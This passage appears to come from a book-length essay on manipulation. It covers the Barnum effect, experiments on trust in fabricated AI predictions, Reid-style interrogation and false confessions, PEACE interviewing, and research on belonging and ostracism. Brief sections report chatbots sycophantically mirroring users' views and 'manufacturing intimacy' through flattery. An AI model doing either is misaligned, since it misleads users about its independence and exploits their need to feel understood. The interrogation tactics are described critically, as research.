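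People who give readings can fool themselves too. Hyman's clients agreed with him so often that he came to believe in palmistry. Then Stanley Jaks, a professional mentalist, suggested that he tell a few clients the opposite of what their palms indicated. These readings were just as successful, which suggests that the lines on the hand made no difference. A fraud worker who has learned a personality test could develop the same unjustified confidence in it when victims agree with their results.

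### Picking out one's own profile

Asking people to pick their own profile out of several is a better test than asking whether a description fits them, which can't distinguish real insight from the Barnum effect. Suppose a reader writes profiles of 100 people. A researcher removes the names and gives each person five profiles, one written for that person and four written for others in the group. If people were only guessing, about 20 of the 100 would choose correctly, and 28 or more would do so only about one time in 30. If 45 chose correctly, the profiles would contain real information about individuals, even though most people had picked the wrong one. With Forer's sketch, all five profiles would be the same, so people could only guess.

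Researchers were already matching descriptions to people when Forer wrote. He reported that these studies had found fairly high validity for the conclusions trained clinicians drew from projective tests, but had not supported graphologists who used unstandardised methods.

The four other profiles have to belong to people of similar age and circumstances, or a pensioner will recognise hers because it mentions retirement. The profiles must also leave out anything the client told the reader. If hers mentions her husband's death in March, she will pick it, but the reader may only be repeating what she said.

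The matching test still relies on how people see themselves. Skepticality's *A Collection of Strange Beliefs, Amusing Deceptions, and Dangerous Delusions* similarly says that a test suggested by Barry Beyerstein is meant to counteract self-deception, not to measure how accurate a personality assessment is. To measure accuracy, researchers would need outside evidence, such as how the person later behaves.

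### Predictions from an AI

Eunhae Lee, Pat Pataranutaporn, Judith Amores and Pattie Maes studied whether people believe an AI's predictions about them when the AI has not analysed them. They ran one experiment and analysed it in two papers, *Super-intelligence or Superstition?* (2024) and *Personal Validation Effect in LLMs* (2026), which appeared at CHI, a conference on human–computer interaction. Lee's master's thesis, *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction* (2024), describes the procedure in detail.

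The 238 participants gave the date, time and place of their birth, took a short personality test and played ten rounds of an investment game with $10,000 of virtual money. The researchers told them that they would receive personal predictions about their future investing from astrology, from their personality results and from an AI. In fact, the researchers had prepared all the predictions in advance. They randomly assigned 119 people to read that they were rational investors who would earn above-average returns, and the other 119 to read that they were impulsive and would do worse than average. Each person saw all three supposed sources in random order and rated each prediction from 1 to 7. These are the averages across the three sources:

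| Rating | Favourable prediction | Unfavourable prediction | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validity | 4.89 | 3.70 | 1.19 |
| Personalisation | 5.18 | 3.70 | 1.48 |
| Reliability | 4.07 | 3.32 | 0.75 |
| Usefulness | 4.34 | 3.61 | 0.73 |

Pataranutaporn and colleagues report that favourable predictions raised perceived validity by 36%, personalisation by 42%, reliability by 27% and usefulness by 22%. These figures come from a statistical model that adjusts for differences between participants. The 36% is a rise from 3.83 to 5.20, or 1.37 points. Because the scale starts at 1 rather than 0, the difference in points is easier to interpret than the percentage.

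Participants who read favourable predictions found them fairly personal, although the text contained no information about the readers. So people can feel that an AI knows them when it has no information about them. But the average ratings for unfavourable predictions were all below 4, the midpoint of the scale, so people tended to reject those. As in the older experiments, flattery may not be the whole explanation. Many participants probably already thought of themselves as sensible with money, in which case the favourable prediction also fitted their beliefs better.

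The supposed source of a prediction mattered less than whether the prediction was favourable. Lee and colleagues found that people rated astrological predictions 0.66 points lower for validity than AI predictions, and rated predictions based on personality about the same as AI ones. The label may not explain the whole gap between astrology and AI, because the introductions to the predictions also differed. The astrological one described the Moon's approach to Saturn.

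People who believed the astrological and personality predictions also tended to believe the AI's. Lee and colleagues see this as a sign of "rational superstition", meaning that people trust AI more from intuition and mental shortcuts than from critical evaluation. Another explanation is that some people give high ratings to everything. People with stronger paranormal beliefs also tended to rate the AI's predictions higher, which is better evidence because the researchers measured those beliefs with a separate questionnaire. Its scores ranged from 15 to 95, and a score 20 points higher went with a rating about 0.4 points higher. The researchers found no evidence that more analytic thinkers were harder to convince.

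### Chatbots and the psychic's method

In 2023 the writer Baldur Bjarnason argued that chatbots reproduce a psychic's method, though nobody designed them to. In his account, enthusiasts are the most likely to keep using a chatbot, just as believers are the most likely to visit a psychic. Publicity leads them to expect intelligence, and talk of "hallucinations" and of the technology's early days excuses its mistakes. The chatbot then produces a statistically likely response to whatever the user has typed. The user takes it as a thoughtful answer to their particular situation and becomes more convinced with each further question.

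Bjarnason also suspected that training on human ratings makes the effect stronger. Raters who lack the time or expertise to check facts will tend to reward answers that sound right, so the training may favour the kinds of statements psychics use. He did not measure how often chatbots make such statements.

His general claim was that language models do not reason and that their apparent intelligence exists only in the user's mind. Results from 2026 have contradicted this: AI systems have proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, and computers have checked the proofs. The Barnum effect depends on a person reading meaning into a statement, so it can't explain why a proof passes a computer check. The argument also had a weak step from the start, because a statistically likely response need not be generic. If someone describes a dispute with a landlord in detail, a likely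 response deals with those details.

Bjarnason's narrower claim is that users supply much of the personal insight they find in a chatbot's replies, which could be true whether or not the chatbot is intelligent. The experiment by Lee and her colleagues partly supports this claim, since people found prepared text personal when they thought an AI had written it about them. Expectations also affected how people experienced real conversations in a study co-authored by Pataranutaporn and described in Scientific American. People who expected a caring AI reported a more positive interaction than those who expected one with bad intentions, although everyone used the same program.

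Chatbots can also use real information about the user, much as a cold reader does once the client starts talking. For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain and colleagues (2025) collected two weeks of conversations between 38 people and a chatbot, then tested how this history changed the answers of several models. They report that the history made the models mirror a user's point of view more only when the models could accurately infer that view from what the user had said. A user may therefore be right that a chatbot's answers match their outlook, but wrong to think that it reached the same view independently.

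An experiment could measure how much of the feeling of being understood comes from the user. Researchers could ask people to describe a personal problem to a chatbot, then show half of them the reply to their own message and half a reply to someone else's message about a similar problem. Everyone would believe the reply was meant for them. If both groups felt almost equally understood, Bjarnason's narrower claim would be largely right. If the second group felt much less understood, the feeling would depend mainly on the chatbot's use of what each person had written.

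## How interrogators use sympathy and claimed knowledge to obtain confessions

Police interrogators, like cold readers, may tell a stranger what he has done and why. But a suspect can't easily leave, and he may go to prison if he agrees. The best-known method is the Reid technique, which John E. Reid, a polygraph examiner, began to develop with Fred Inbau in Chicago in the 1940s. They published the first edition of their manual in 1962. According to *Police-Induced Confessions, 2.0* (Kassin, Cleary and colleagues, 2025), a research review by seven specialists, the technique has influenced American police more than any other approach, and hundreds of thousands of investigators have learned it.

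### Reading guilt from behaviour

The technique begins with an interview in which the investigator doesn't yet accuse anybody. He asks 15 to 20 questions that the manual calls "behavior-provoking" and watches how the person answers. Slouching, looking away and being reluctant to speculate about who committed the crime are supposedly signs of guilt. If the investigator decides the person is lying, he moves on to an interrogation.

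Research doesn't support the claim that interrogators can detect guilt. Kassin and colleagues report that ordinary people correctly distinguish lies from truth about 54% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing, and that training and experience don't significantly improve accuracy. Many of the cues investigators learn to look for, such as eye contact and changes of posture, are not reliable signs of lying. Studies of the Reid interview found that answers to its special questions did not predict guilt.

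If police interview 100 people, 20 of whom are guilty, and correctly judge 54% of the guilty and 54% of the innocent, they will go on to interrogate about 11 guilty people and 37 innocent ones.

An interrogator who wrongly believes a suspect is guilty may also make the suspect seem guilty. In a 2003 experiment by Kassin and others, participants questioned other participants, only some of whom had committed a mock crime. The researchers had led each questioner to expect either guilt or innocence. Those who expected guilt asked more incriminating questions and pushed harder for a confession. This made the suspects sound defensive, and people who later listened to tapes of the questioning tended to judge them guilty even when they were innocent.

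Innocent people often agree to such questioning. In a mock-crime experiment from 2004, 81% of innocent participants waived their right to silence, compared with 36% of guilty ones. Most of the innocent ones said they had done nothing wrong or had nothing to hide. Kassin and colleagues link this to people's general tendency to overestimate how well others can see their inner states. An innocent suspect may therefore expect the interrogator to understand him before the interrogator says anything sympathetic.

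### Nine steps to a confession

The interrogation takes place in a small, bare room, away from the suspect's family and friends. It has nine steps:

1. The investigator tells the suspect that the evidence shows he committed the crime.
2. He offers excuses for the crime, or shifts the blame to other people or to circumstances.
3. He discourages or interrupts denials.
4. When the suspect gives a reason why he couldn't or wouldn't have done it, the investigator uses that reason to steer him towards an admission.
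5. He shows sincerity to keep the suspect receptive.
6. Once the suspect goes quiet and listens, the investigator moves from excuses towards a choice between two versions of the crime.
7. He asks the "alternative question", which puts that choice to the suspect.
8. He has the suspect repeat the admission in front of witnesses and add details that support it.
9. He records the confession in writing, on audio or on video.

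An example of the alternative question is "Are you a cold-blooded killer or was this an accident?" Either answer is an admission. The suspect can still say he didn't do it, but that isn't one of the choices offered.

The excuses in the second step are a form of minimisation, in which an interrogator makes a crime seem less serious by offering sympathy and moral justification. An investigator might tell a suspected thief that his company is to blame because nobody could support a family on what it pays. In a survey of 631 North American investigators, respondents said they often offered sympathy, moral justifications and excuses.

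The investigator thus claims to know both that the suspect committed the crime and why. He can make the second claim with very little accurate understanding. Training materials supply ready-made excuses for car theft, arson, blackmail and other crimes, and an investigator can try different ones until the suspect responds, much as Hyman's palm reader dropped topics that didn't interest his client. A guilty suspect who reacts to talk of unpaid bills may reveal his real motive, but if the suspect is innocent, the investigator is describing a motive that doesn't exist.

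### Voluntary, compliant and internalised false confessions

In 1985 Saul Kassin and Lawrence Wrightsman divided false confessions into three kinds, and most researchers still use some version of their scheme.

People make voluntary false confessions without any pressure from the police. About 200 people confessed to the 1932 kidnapping of the aviator Charles Lindbergh's infant son. Some want notoriety, and one man confessed to a murder to impress his girlfriend. Perhaps the most common motive is to protect someone else. In one study, 17% of young detainees said they had falsely confessed to police, and about half of those said they had done it to protect another person.

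In a compliant false confession, the suspect knows he is innocent but confesses to escape the interrogation or to gain something, such as sleep, a phone call or permission to go home. In 1989, after long interrogations, five teenagers confessed to taking part in an attack on a woman jogging in New York's Central Park. Each played down his own part, cast the others as the main attackers and expected to go home afterwards. They soon retracted their confessions, but juries convicted them. Years later a serial rapist, Matias Reyes, confessed to attacking her alone, and DNA tests confirmed his guilt.

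In an internalised false confession, the suspect comes to believe that he may have committed the crime. Peter Reilly was 18 when he found his mother beaten to death in 1973. During hours of interrogation, police told him he had failed a polygraph test and that such tests were infallible. "This test is giving me doubts right now," he said. Hours later he said it really looked as if he had done it, and he later described slashing his mother's throat with a razor. He was innocent, and was released and exonerated soon after his conviction.

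The Beatrice Six were six people wrongfully convicted of a murder in Nebraska. Four of them confessed after hearing that evidence implicated them and after a police psychologist suggested they had repressed their memories of the killing. DNA evidence cleared them 20 years later, but two still had vivid false memories of committing the crime.

Forer's students could compare each line of their personality sketch with what they remembered about themselves. The psychologist in Nebraska took that check away, because repression would explain why the suspects remembered nothing, so their lack of memories no longer counted as evidence of innocence. This is an unusually clear case of someone gaining influence by claiming to know another person's mind while being wrong about it. But the suspects had also heard that there was evidence against them, and we can't tell from this case how much each claim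 contributed.

In *False Confessions* (2024), a review critical of much of this research, Welner, DeLisi and Janusewski propose five types of false confession instead of three. They separate out confessions made to protect someone, and add "leverage" confessions, in which a suspect hears that a companion has incriminated him and admits to a smaller role to limit the damage. They reject the older term "coerced" for internalised confessions because suspects who make them don't feel coerced. They argue that such a confession requires a suspect who distrusts his own memory and believes the police are there to help him. They therefore give apparent helpfulness a larger role here than many other accounts do.

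Welner and colleagues also say that most types of false confession don't involve police misconduct. That depends partly on what the law counts as misconduct. In the United States, police may generally lie to suspects about evidence, so an interrogator can obtain a false confession without breaking any rule, for example by falsely claiming to have found the suspect's fingerprint.

### Claiming to have proof

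Marty Tankleff was 17 when he found his parents lying in pools of blood. He denied attacking them for several hours. Then a detective told him, falsely, that his father had woken up in hospital and named him as the attacker. His father was in a coma and soon died. Tankleff broke down and confessed, and it took 18 years to clear him. Gary Gauger was 41 when he found his parents murdered. Detectives told him falsely that they had found blood-soaked clothes in his bedroom and that he had failed a polygraph. He concluded that he must have killed his parents during an alcoholic blackout.

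Kassin and Kiechel (1996), in *The Social Psychology of False Confessions*, tested whether false evidence causes innocent people to confess. They had 79 students type characters read aloud at a slow or fast pace, and warned them not to touch the ALT key because this would crash the computer. The computer then crashed by itself, and the experimenter accused them of pressing the key and asked them to sign a confession. For some students, a woman posing as another participant said she had seen them press it. This false witness raised the share who signed from 48% to 94%. Everyone who had typed quickly and faced the witness signed, compared with 35% of those who had typed slowly and faced no witness. Some students also came to believe that they had pressed the key.

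These students were accused of an accident that might easily have happened, so many of them may not have been as sure of their innocence as a murder suspect usually is. Other experiments have partly met this objection. In 2009, Robert Nash and Kimberley Wade edited video so that it showed participants taking money from the "bank" in a gambling game. All of them confessed, and most came to believe they had taken it. Researchers have also obtained false confessions to deliberate cheating by claiming to have evidence, though some such experiments found no effect.

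False evidence may also make guilty people less likely to confess. In an experiment by Laura Smalarz and colleagues, guilty participants confessed less often when the interrogator claimed to have a witness. This may be because a guilty person knows what happened and can recognise a bluff, whereas an innocent person cannot know what the police might have found.

### What people hear in an excuse

US courts generally exclude confessions that police obtained by explicitly promising leniency, because an innocent person might confess to get a lighter punishment. Interrogators can offer moral excuses without promising leniency, but suspects may still infer that confessing will get them a lighter punishment.

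Kassin and Karlyn McNall tested this in 1991 by giving people transcripts of a murder suspect's interrogation. In one version the detective promised leniency in return for a confession. In another he blamed the victim but promised nothing, and in a third he did neither. People who read the version in which he blamed the victim expected a lighter sentence than those who read the neutral version, as if he had made a promise. Timothy Luke and Fabiana Alceste found in 2020 that when a detective offered moral excuses, people thought the crime was less serious and so expected a lighter sentence, even though they did not believe the detective had directly promised anything.

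Redlich and colleagues (2020), in *Pragmatic implication in the interrogation room*, compared adults with juveniles. Both groups were about three times as likely to advise a hypothetical suspect to confess when the interrogator stated or implied leniency. But only the adults clearly expected a lighter sentence, so the juveniles may have had another reason for their advice. When the interrogator stated or implied leniency, the juveniles also thought he was fairer than the adults did.

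Laura Fallon and Brent Snook reported in 2021 that people took minimisation to imply leniency, yet thought the tactic respectful, ethical and harmless. They compared it to the Trojan horse. Judges and jurors who watch a recorded interrogation may therefore approve of the interrogator's kindness and not notice the pressure it puts on the suspect.

*Investigating True and False Confessions Within a Novel Experimental Paradigm* (Russano, Meissner and colleagues, 2005) reports the most useful experiment on minimisation, because it included guilty people as well as innocent ones. The researchers recruited 330 students to solve logic problems, each with a partner who secretly worked for the researchers. In half of the sessions, the partner asked for help on a problem they were supposed to solve alone. Most students gave it, which broke the rules and made them guilty. In the other sessions she didn't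 ask, so those students were innocent.

An experimenter who didn't know which students were guilty then accused each one of sharing answers. He said the professor was annoyed and might treat it as cheating, and he asked the student to sign a confession. With some students he used minimisation, expressing sympathy and saying things like "I'm sure you didn't realize what a big deal it was." He offered others a deal: if they returned for another session without credit, the matter would probably end there. The remaining students received both tactics or neither.

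The first three columns of figures below come from the experiment. The last two show what share of confessions would be true if an imagined group of suspects confessed at the same rates.

| Tactic | Guilty who confessed | Innocent who confessed | Ratio | True confessions if half the suspects are guilty | True confessions if a fifth are guilty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 46% | 6% | 7.7 | 88% | 66% |
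| Deal | 72% | 14% | 5.1 | 84% | 56% |
| Minimisation | 81% | 18% | 4.5 | 82% | 53% |
| Both | 87% | 43% | 2.0 | 67% | 34% |

The ratio measures how strongly a confession points to guilt. With neither tactic, a guilty student was 7.7 times as likely to confess as an innocent one. With both, a guilty student was twice as likely to confess, so a confession was much weaker evidence of guilt. If a fifth of the suspects were guilty, about two thirds of the confessions obtained with both tactics would be false.

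Minimisation helped to catch guilty students. Out of 100 guilty and 100 innocent people, it would produce 35 extra true confessions and 12 extra false ones. Kassin and colleagues write that it increased false confessions even more than true ones. This is correct as a ratio, since false confessions tripled while true ones rose by about three quarters, but the tactic added more true confessions than false ones. Russano and colleagues found no significant difference between its effects on guilty and innocent students.

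The 6% figure is also uncertain because it represents about two people, as each combination of tactic and guilt had roughly 37 students. If four innocent students had confessed without any tactic, the ratio in the top row would have been about 4.3, slightly lower than the ratio for minimisation. The very low ratio for both tactics together is harder to attribute to chance.

Students also rated how much pressure they felt to confess, from 0 to 10. Innocent students reported more pressure with minimisation (5.2) than without it (3.5), so the sympathy that Fallon and Snook's observers considered harmless added to the pressure on them. Guilty students reported about the same pressure either way.

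### Does sympathy work because suspects feel understood?

A suspect might respond to sympathy because he feels understood or because he expects leniency. The evidence is stronger for the expectation of leniency. *Minimization and maximization techniques* (Horgan, Russano and colleagues, 2012) distinguished tactics that change what suspects expect to happen if they confess from tactics that don't. The first kind affected both the decision to confess and how strongly a confession indicated guilt.

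Suspects also seem more likely to confess when they feel at ease with the interrogator. Jonathan Vallano and colleagues found in 2022 that minimisation was particularly effective when the interviewer had first built rapport, meaning a cooperative personal connection. In another experiment, 120 people were falsely accused of stealing a gift voucher, and a friendly interviewer obtained more false confessions than a stern one. Trust may make an implied promise of leniency more believable. If so, understanding and leniency work together, and their effects are hard to separate.

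Interrogators used both sympathy and claimed knowledge on Brendan Dassey, whose case the television series *Making a Murderer* made famous. A detective who had befriended him said "It's not your fault" and told him he had done nothing wrong. Shortly after agreeing to confess to murder, Dassey asked whether he would be back at school in time for a project, which suggests that he had badly misjudged what would happen to him. His confession is disputed but has not been proven false, and he was still in prison when Kassin and colleagues published their review.

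Exhaustion can also produce confessions, even when the interrogator doesn't seem to understand the suspect. Steven Drizin and Richard Leo studied 125 proven false confessions and found that the interrogations with recorded times lasted 16.3 hours on average. Ordinary interrogations usually take between half an hour and two hours. Police may question people for longer about serious crimes, so the comparison doesn't prove that length caused the confessions. But experimental evidence also suggests that exhaustion plays a part. When researchers repeated the computer-crash experiment, they kept some participants awake all night, and these participants were more likely to sign a false confession in the morning.

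### Combining the experiments

*Interview and interrogation methods and their effects on true and false confessions* (Catlin, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) combined 29 experiments, most of them with American college students, to compare three approaches. Accusatorial interrogation uses minimisation, false evidence and other tactics to obtain a confession. Information-gathering interviews aim to get a full account from the suspect. Direct questioning, the control, means simply asking people whether they did it.

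The odds of a false confession were about three times as high with accusatorial tactics as with direct questioning (an odds ratio of 3.03), and more than four times as high as with information-gathering (4.41). Kassin and colleagues cite separate figures for false evidence and minimisation from a 2023 version of the analysis, which differ slightly from the published ones:

| Effect on false confessions | Odds ratio, 2023 | Odds ratio, 2024 (95% confidence interval) |
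|---|---|---|
| False evidence compared with direct questioning | 2.88 | 2.98 (1.59 to 5.59) |
| False evidence compared with information-gathering | 4.34 | 4.47 (1.46 to 13.68) |
| Minimisation compared with direct questioning | 2.61 | Not statistically significant |
| Minimisation compared with information-gathering | 4.00 | About 4 (1.2 to 12.5) |

The intervals in the second and fourth rows are very wide. Some pairs of methods had only one direct comparison, so Catlin and colleagues relied heavily on indirect ones. (If one study compares minimisation with direct questioning and another compares direct questioning with information-gathering, researchers can estimate how minimisation compares with information-gathering.) The direct and indirect estimates for individual tactics did not always agree, and Catlin's team advises caution. They also found signs that studies with striking results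 on false confessions were more likely to be published, which would exaggerate the gap between accusatorial tactics and direct questioning.

Suppose that 50% of guilty people and 10% of innocent people confess under direct questioning. Based on the combined odds ratios, accusatorial tactics would bring confessions from about 57% of the guilty and 25% of the innocent, and information-gathering from about 71% of the guilty and 7% of the innocent. For guilty people, the differences between accusatorial tactics and the other two methods were not statistically significant. The evidence that accusatorial tactics increase false confessions is therefore stronger than the evidence that they increase true ones.

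### How often people confess falsely

Welner and colleagues counted 3,608 exonerations in the National Registry of Exonerations, which records cases in the United States since 1989. The innocent person had confessed in 455 of these (13%), and in 23% of the homicide cases. The Innocence Project, which uses DNA to investigate possible wrongful convictions, reports that false confessions contributed to nearly 30% of DNA exonerations, but it also counts cases in which a codefendant's confession implicated the person. A European registry that opened in 2024 had recorded 136 exonerations in 20 countries, 37% of which involved false confessions.

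These figures describe people whom the courts convicted and later cleared, so they do not mean that 13% or 37% of confessions are false. Calculating how often confessions are false would require knowing how many people confess and how many of them are innocent, and nobody has either number. The registries leave out innocent people whom police released before trial, those who pleaded guilty to a lesser charge and whose cases nobody reinvestigated, and those still in prison whose innocence nobody has proved.

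The legal scholar Paul Cassell nevertheless tried in 1998 to estimate how often false confessions lead to wrongful convictions. Welner and colleagues report his result as one in every 30,000 convictions, or 0.006%, but one in 30,000 is about 0.003%. Leo and Richard Ofshe replied that no estimate was feasible, because police did not record their interrogations or keep suitable statistics, and most false confessions went unreported. The two sides also disagreed about which disputed confessions were false. More recordings would help future researchers, but they wouldn't show who was guilty.

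### The case for the Reid technique

Inbau and his co-authors argue in the manual that offering suspects excuses does not amount to promising leniency, and that suspects who expect it are engaging in "wishful thinking". Kassin and colleagues answer that people who only read a transcript make the same inference, although they have nothing to gain from it. That answer seems good, because people routinely understand more than a speaker literally says. An interrogator who calls a killing an accident can expect a suspect to know that accidents carry lighter sentences. Even if wishful thinking did explain the inference, an innocent suspect who confessed because of it would be in just as much trouble.

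The manual also claims that its methods persuade guilty people to confess without leading innocent people to do so. Russano and colleagues pointed out in 2005 that this claim was made without any scientific data.

Welner and DeLisi (2025) raise a more serious objection in the conclusion to *False Confessions* that Reid published on its website. They argue that students in a laboratory don't resemble criminal suspects and that their questioners don't resemble police officers. A student who signs a form about a crashed computer risks very little, so we can't use the 94% in that experiment to estimate how many innocent people would confess to murder. On the other hand, researchers can't ethically keep students in a room for 16 hours or threaten them with life in prison. Laboratory rates could therefore be too high or too low.

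But studies of real interrogations have a worse problem, because researchers usually don't know which suspects were guilty. They can count confessions but can't tell the true ones from the false. Catlin and colleagues restricted their analysis to experiments for that reason. Experimenters also take their scripts from real interrogation manuals, and the same tactics appear in many proven false confessions. The experiments are reasonable evidence about which methods are riskier, but not about how many suspects would confess under each method in a police station.

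Welner and DeLisi conclude that suspects confess mainly because they think there is proof of their guilt. This is a reason not to use false evidence, since an interrogator who invents proof can make an innocent suspect think there is proof too. Like Kassin and colleagues, they recommend video recording.

### Interviewing to gather information

In 1972 three boys in London confessed to arson after police manipulated them, and two of them also confessed to killing Maxwell Confait. The Court of Appeal overturned their convictions three years later. The case led to the Police and Criminal Evidence Act, which since 1986 has required police in England and Wales to record interviews, allow eight hours' continuous rest in every 24 and provide an "appropriate adult" for vulnerable suspects. Officers still used tactics much like Reid's until further miscarriages of justice, including the Birmingham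 Six and Guildford Four cases, led the authorities to introduce a new method in 1992.

The PEACE method is named after its stages. Officers plan and prepare the interview, engage the suspect and explain the procedure, obtain an account, close the interview, and evaluate what they have learned. Their aim is to get accurate information, whether or not it points to the suspect. They should keep an open mind and check what the suspect says against other evidence, but they may keep asking questions rather than accept the first answer.

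Suppose police have a photograph of a suspect's car near a burgled shop. A Reid interrogator might begin by announcing that the evidence proves his guilt. An information-gathering interviewer could first ask where he was that evening and who had used his car, then show him the photograph. If he had said the car never left his garage, he now has to explain the photograph. An innocent man might already have mentioned driving past the shop on his way home. The interviewer learns something from either answer without pretending to know what happened.

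Interviewers who use PEACE also try to build rapport, such as by listening attentively. The experiments suggest that this is usually less dangerous than offering excuses, but they don't show that people talk because of a close personal bond. In one study in the review by Catlin and colleagues, real police officers questioned 234 men about cheating. Building a relationship brought more confessions from the guilty men than direct questioning did, and none of the innocent men confessed under any method. In another study, with 169 students, rapport made no difference. A small study of 57 guilty students found that interviewers who built rapport around the procedure and each person's role got more confessions than those who tried to form a personal bond, so clear explanations may sometimes be more effective than warmth.

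Rapport can become manipulative too. Catlin and colleagues note that interviewers who mislead a suspect into thinking they are working in his interest are in effect using minimisation. The detective who despises a robber but expresses sympathy for him would be doing this, even if he never mentioned leniency or lied about evidence.

Australia, New Zealand and Norway have adopted PEACE or similar methods, and in 2015 the Royal Canadian Mounted Police introduced a standard influenced by PEACE. In the United States, an interrogation group led by the FBI has supported research on information-gathering methods. Wicklander-Zulawski, a large American training firm, stopped teaching the Reid technique in 2017, citing the risk of false confessions.

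### Limits on deception

In *Brown v. Mississippi* (1936), the US Supreme Court overturned the convictions of three Black men whom officers had beaten until they confessed, and American police moved towards psychological methods. The Court has sometimes objected to those too. In *Leyra v. Denno* (1954), it overturned the conviction of a man suspected of killing his parents. Police had brought in a doctor, supposedly to relieve the man's sinus pain, but the doctor was a psychiatrist skilled in hypnosis who drew a confession out of the exhausted suspect. However, in *Frazier v. Cupp* (1969) the Court held that deception by police does not by itself make a confession inadmissible, which allows them to lie about evidence.

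Much of the world is stricter than the United States. German law, for instance, bans deception in interrogations. Several US state legislatures have passed bills since 2021 to limit police deception of young suspects, and others were considering similar bills in early 2025. By then about 30 states also required police to video-record interrogations of suspects in custody for some or all crimes. Kassin and colleagues want to go further and ban false evidence and excuses that imply leniency, limit the length of interrogations, and require police to have evidence against someone before interrogating them.

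A limit that protects only young people would cover a 17-year-old like Tankleff but not a 41-year-old like Gauger. A ban on false evidence would protect both from invented witnesses and bloodstains, but an interrogator could still tell either of them that anybody in his position might have done the same.

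## The needs for recognition, attention and importance

A suspect may welcome a detective's sympathy because he thinks it means a lighter sentence. Ruth, the office worker who sent Martin her firm's costings, wasn't in trouble, but Martin gave her appreciation, listened patiently and made her feel that her work mattered. Psychologists have several theories about why people want these things, and people who recruit spies have practical advice on how to provide them.

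### Four theories

Baumeister and Leary (1995), in *The Need to Belong*, proposed that people have a strong drive to form and keep at least a few lasting relationships. Satisfying this drive requires frequent, pleasant contact with the same few people and lasting concern for each other's welfare. Chatting with a different stranger on the train every morning isn't enough, and neither is having a loving brother who never calls. They call this a need rather than a want because they expect people who lack such relationships to suffer more than passing unhappiness. They say that finding many people who live happy, healthy lives in isolation would prove them wrong.

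Two of Baumeister and Leary's predictions bear on manipulation. People who already have enough relationships should be less eager for new ones, so a friendly stranger should have less effect on them. They also predict that one relationship can partly replace another, and imagine a young man without family or close friends who is content because he is deeply involved in a radical political movement.

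Leary is also known for sociometer theory, which treats self-esteem as a gauge of acceptance. Wood and Hales (2024), in *Basic Psychological Needs and Extremism*, describe it as the idea that self-esteem detects threats to belonging. Someone whose colleagues stop inviting him to lunch starts to think less of himself, and the discomfort pushes him to win them back. If the theory is right, flattery could raise his self-esteem even when nobody has become fonder of him.

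Rosenberg and McCullough introduced the idea of mattering in 1981. *Aligning the Facets of Mattering With Descriptions of the Experiences of Adolescents* (Flett, 2026) explains that they divided it into three parts: other people value us, notice us, and depend on us. Later researchers added others, including feeling appreciated and believing that people would miss us if we were gone. Rosenberg and McCullough distinguished mattering from self-esteem. For example, a man can think highly of himself and still suspect that nobody would notice if he moved away.

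The psychologist Arie Kruglanski and his colleagues study the quest for significance, which *From Oppression to Violence* describes as the need "to make a difference" and "to be someone". In their theory, three kinds of event can set off the quest: a loss of significance, such as a humiliation; the threat of such a loss; and a chance to gain a great deal of significance, for example by becoming a hero or a martyr. Mattering mostly concerns the people around us, whereas someone can seek significance in the eyes of strangers or future generations.

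The need for attention corresponds to the part of mattering that concerns being noticed. The need for recognition is closest to the acceptance that self-esteem is supposed to track, and the need for importance covers both the rest of mattering and the quest for significance. People can satisfy one of these needs without satisfying another. Ruth may have had close friends and a loving family but no recognition at work. A night cleaner may know that a hospital depends on her even though nobody there has learned her name. *Ostracism increases social susceptibility* (Carter-Sowell, Chen and Williams, 2008) mentions the serial killer known as BTK, who complained to the press that his murders hadn't brought him enough attention. He wanted people to notice him and didn't care whether they approved.

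### Why it is rewarding to feel understood

Each of the three feelings in Reis and Shaver's model of intimacy (being understood, validated and cared for) meets one of these needs. Understanding a person requires paying attention to them, so feeling understood includes feeling noticed. Validation is a form of recognition. People usually make an effort for those who matter to them, so a listener who has clearly made an effort makes the speaker feel important.

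Flett studied comments from 363 adolescents who had read about mattering in the New York Times and described times when they felt they mattered. One felt extremely important when somebody mentioned a small detail the adolescent had told them long before, which showed that the person had listened and cared enough to remember.

Between friends this inference is usually sound, because getting to know someone takes effort and friends seldom have an ulterior motive for it. It fails when the effort has another purpose, as with a salesman who keeps notes on his customers' children. It also fails when there was no effort, as with Martin's remark that people underestimated Ruth. Chatbots can produce the same feeling by treating a mundane remark as a brave confession and then welcoming it. Hiniker, Chen and colleagues call this pattern manufacturing intimacy in *Defining Relationship-Based Deceptive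 Patterns*.

Flett's respondents had just read an explanation of the theory, and he acknowledges that interpreting their comments was subjective, so the comments illustrate the theory more than they test it. The evidence that mattering affects people's health is mostly correlational. In four large samples, Rosenberg and McCullough found less depression among adolescents who felt they mattered to their parents. *The Matter of Mattering* reports two studies in which a sense of mattering helped account statistically for the links between loneliness and both depression and suicidality. Mattering may protect people from depression, but the correlation could also arise because depression can make people feel that they don't matter.

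### What people do after others ignore them

Experiments can show cause and effect more clearly, and the usual one uses a computer game called Cyberball. The participant controls one of three figures throwing a ball and believes that real people control the other two, although a program does. In one version everyone gets a fair share of the throws, while in the other the participant receives the ball twice at the start and then never again.

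*The Ordinal Effects of Ostracism* (Hartgerink, van Beest and colleagues, 2015) combined 120 Cyberball experiments, which had 11,869 participants in total. On average, excluded players felt worse than included ones by more than 1.4 standard deviations, a very large effect in psychology. If scores follow a bell curve, the average excluded player felt worse than about 92% of the included players. The effect appeared in both sexes and across ages and countries. In earlier experiments, players felt just as bad when they knew a computer was ignoring them.

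Those results mostly concern feelings. Only 14 of the 120 experiments began by measuring how participants treated other people, for instance by asking for a donation, and only 14 ended with such a measure. The results therefore give little evidence that people who feel hurt by a game would hand over a confidential file.

Carter-Sowell and colleagues tested whether exclusion also makes people more compliant. Sixty-five students played Cyberball for about five minutes and then went to a waiting room, where a stranger who secretly worked for the researchers asked them to pledge money to a marching band. The excluded students pledged significantly more on average (p ≈ 0.013). More of them pledged something (58%, compared with 32% of the included students), but that difference was not statistically significant.

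This is the most direct evidence that an unmet need makes people easier to influence, but it is weak. The study was small, and the students pledged money without having to pay it immediately. Every group played the game, so we can't tell whether exclusion made students more generous or inclusion made them less so. The researchers suggest that excluded people may also be more vulnerable to con artists and cult recruiters, but they didn't test this.

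The experiment can't separate the needs from one another either. After the game, the researchers asked about belonging, self-esteem, control and meaningful existence. The students' answers to all four were so closely related that the researchers merged them into a single score. Self-esteem fell after exclusion, as sociometer theory implies it should, but so did belonging, control and meaningful existence.

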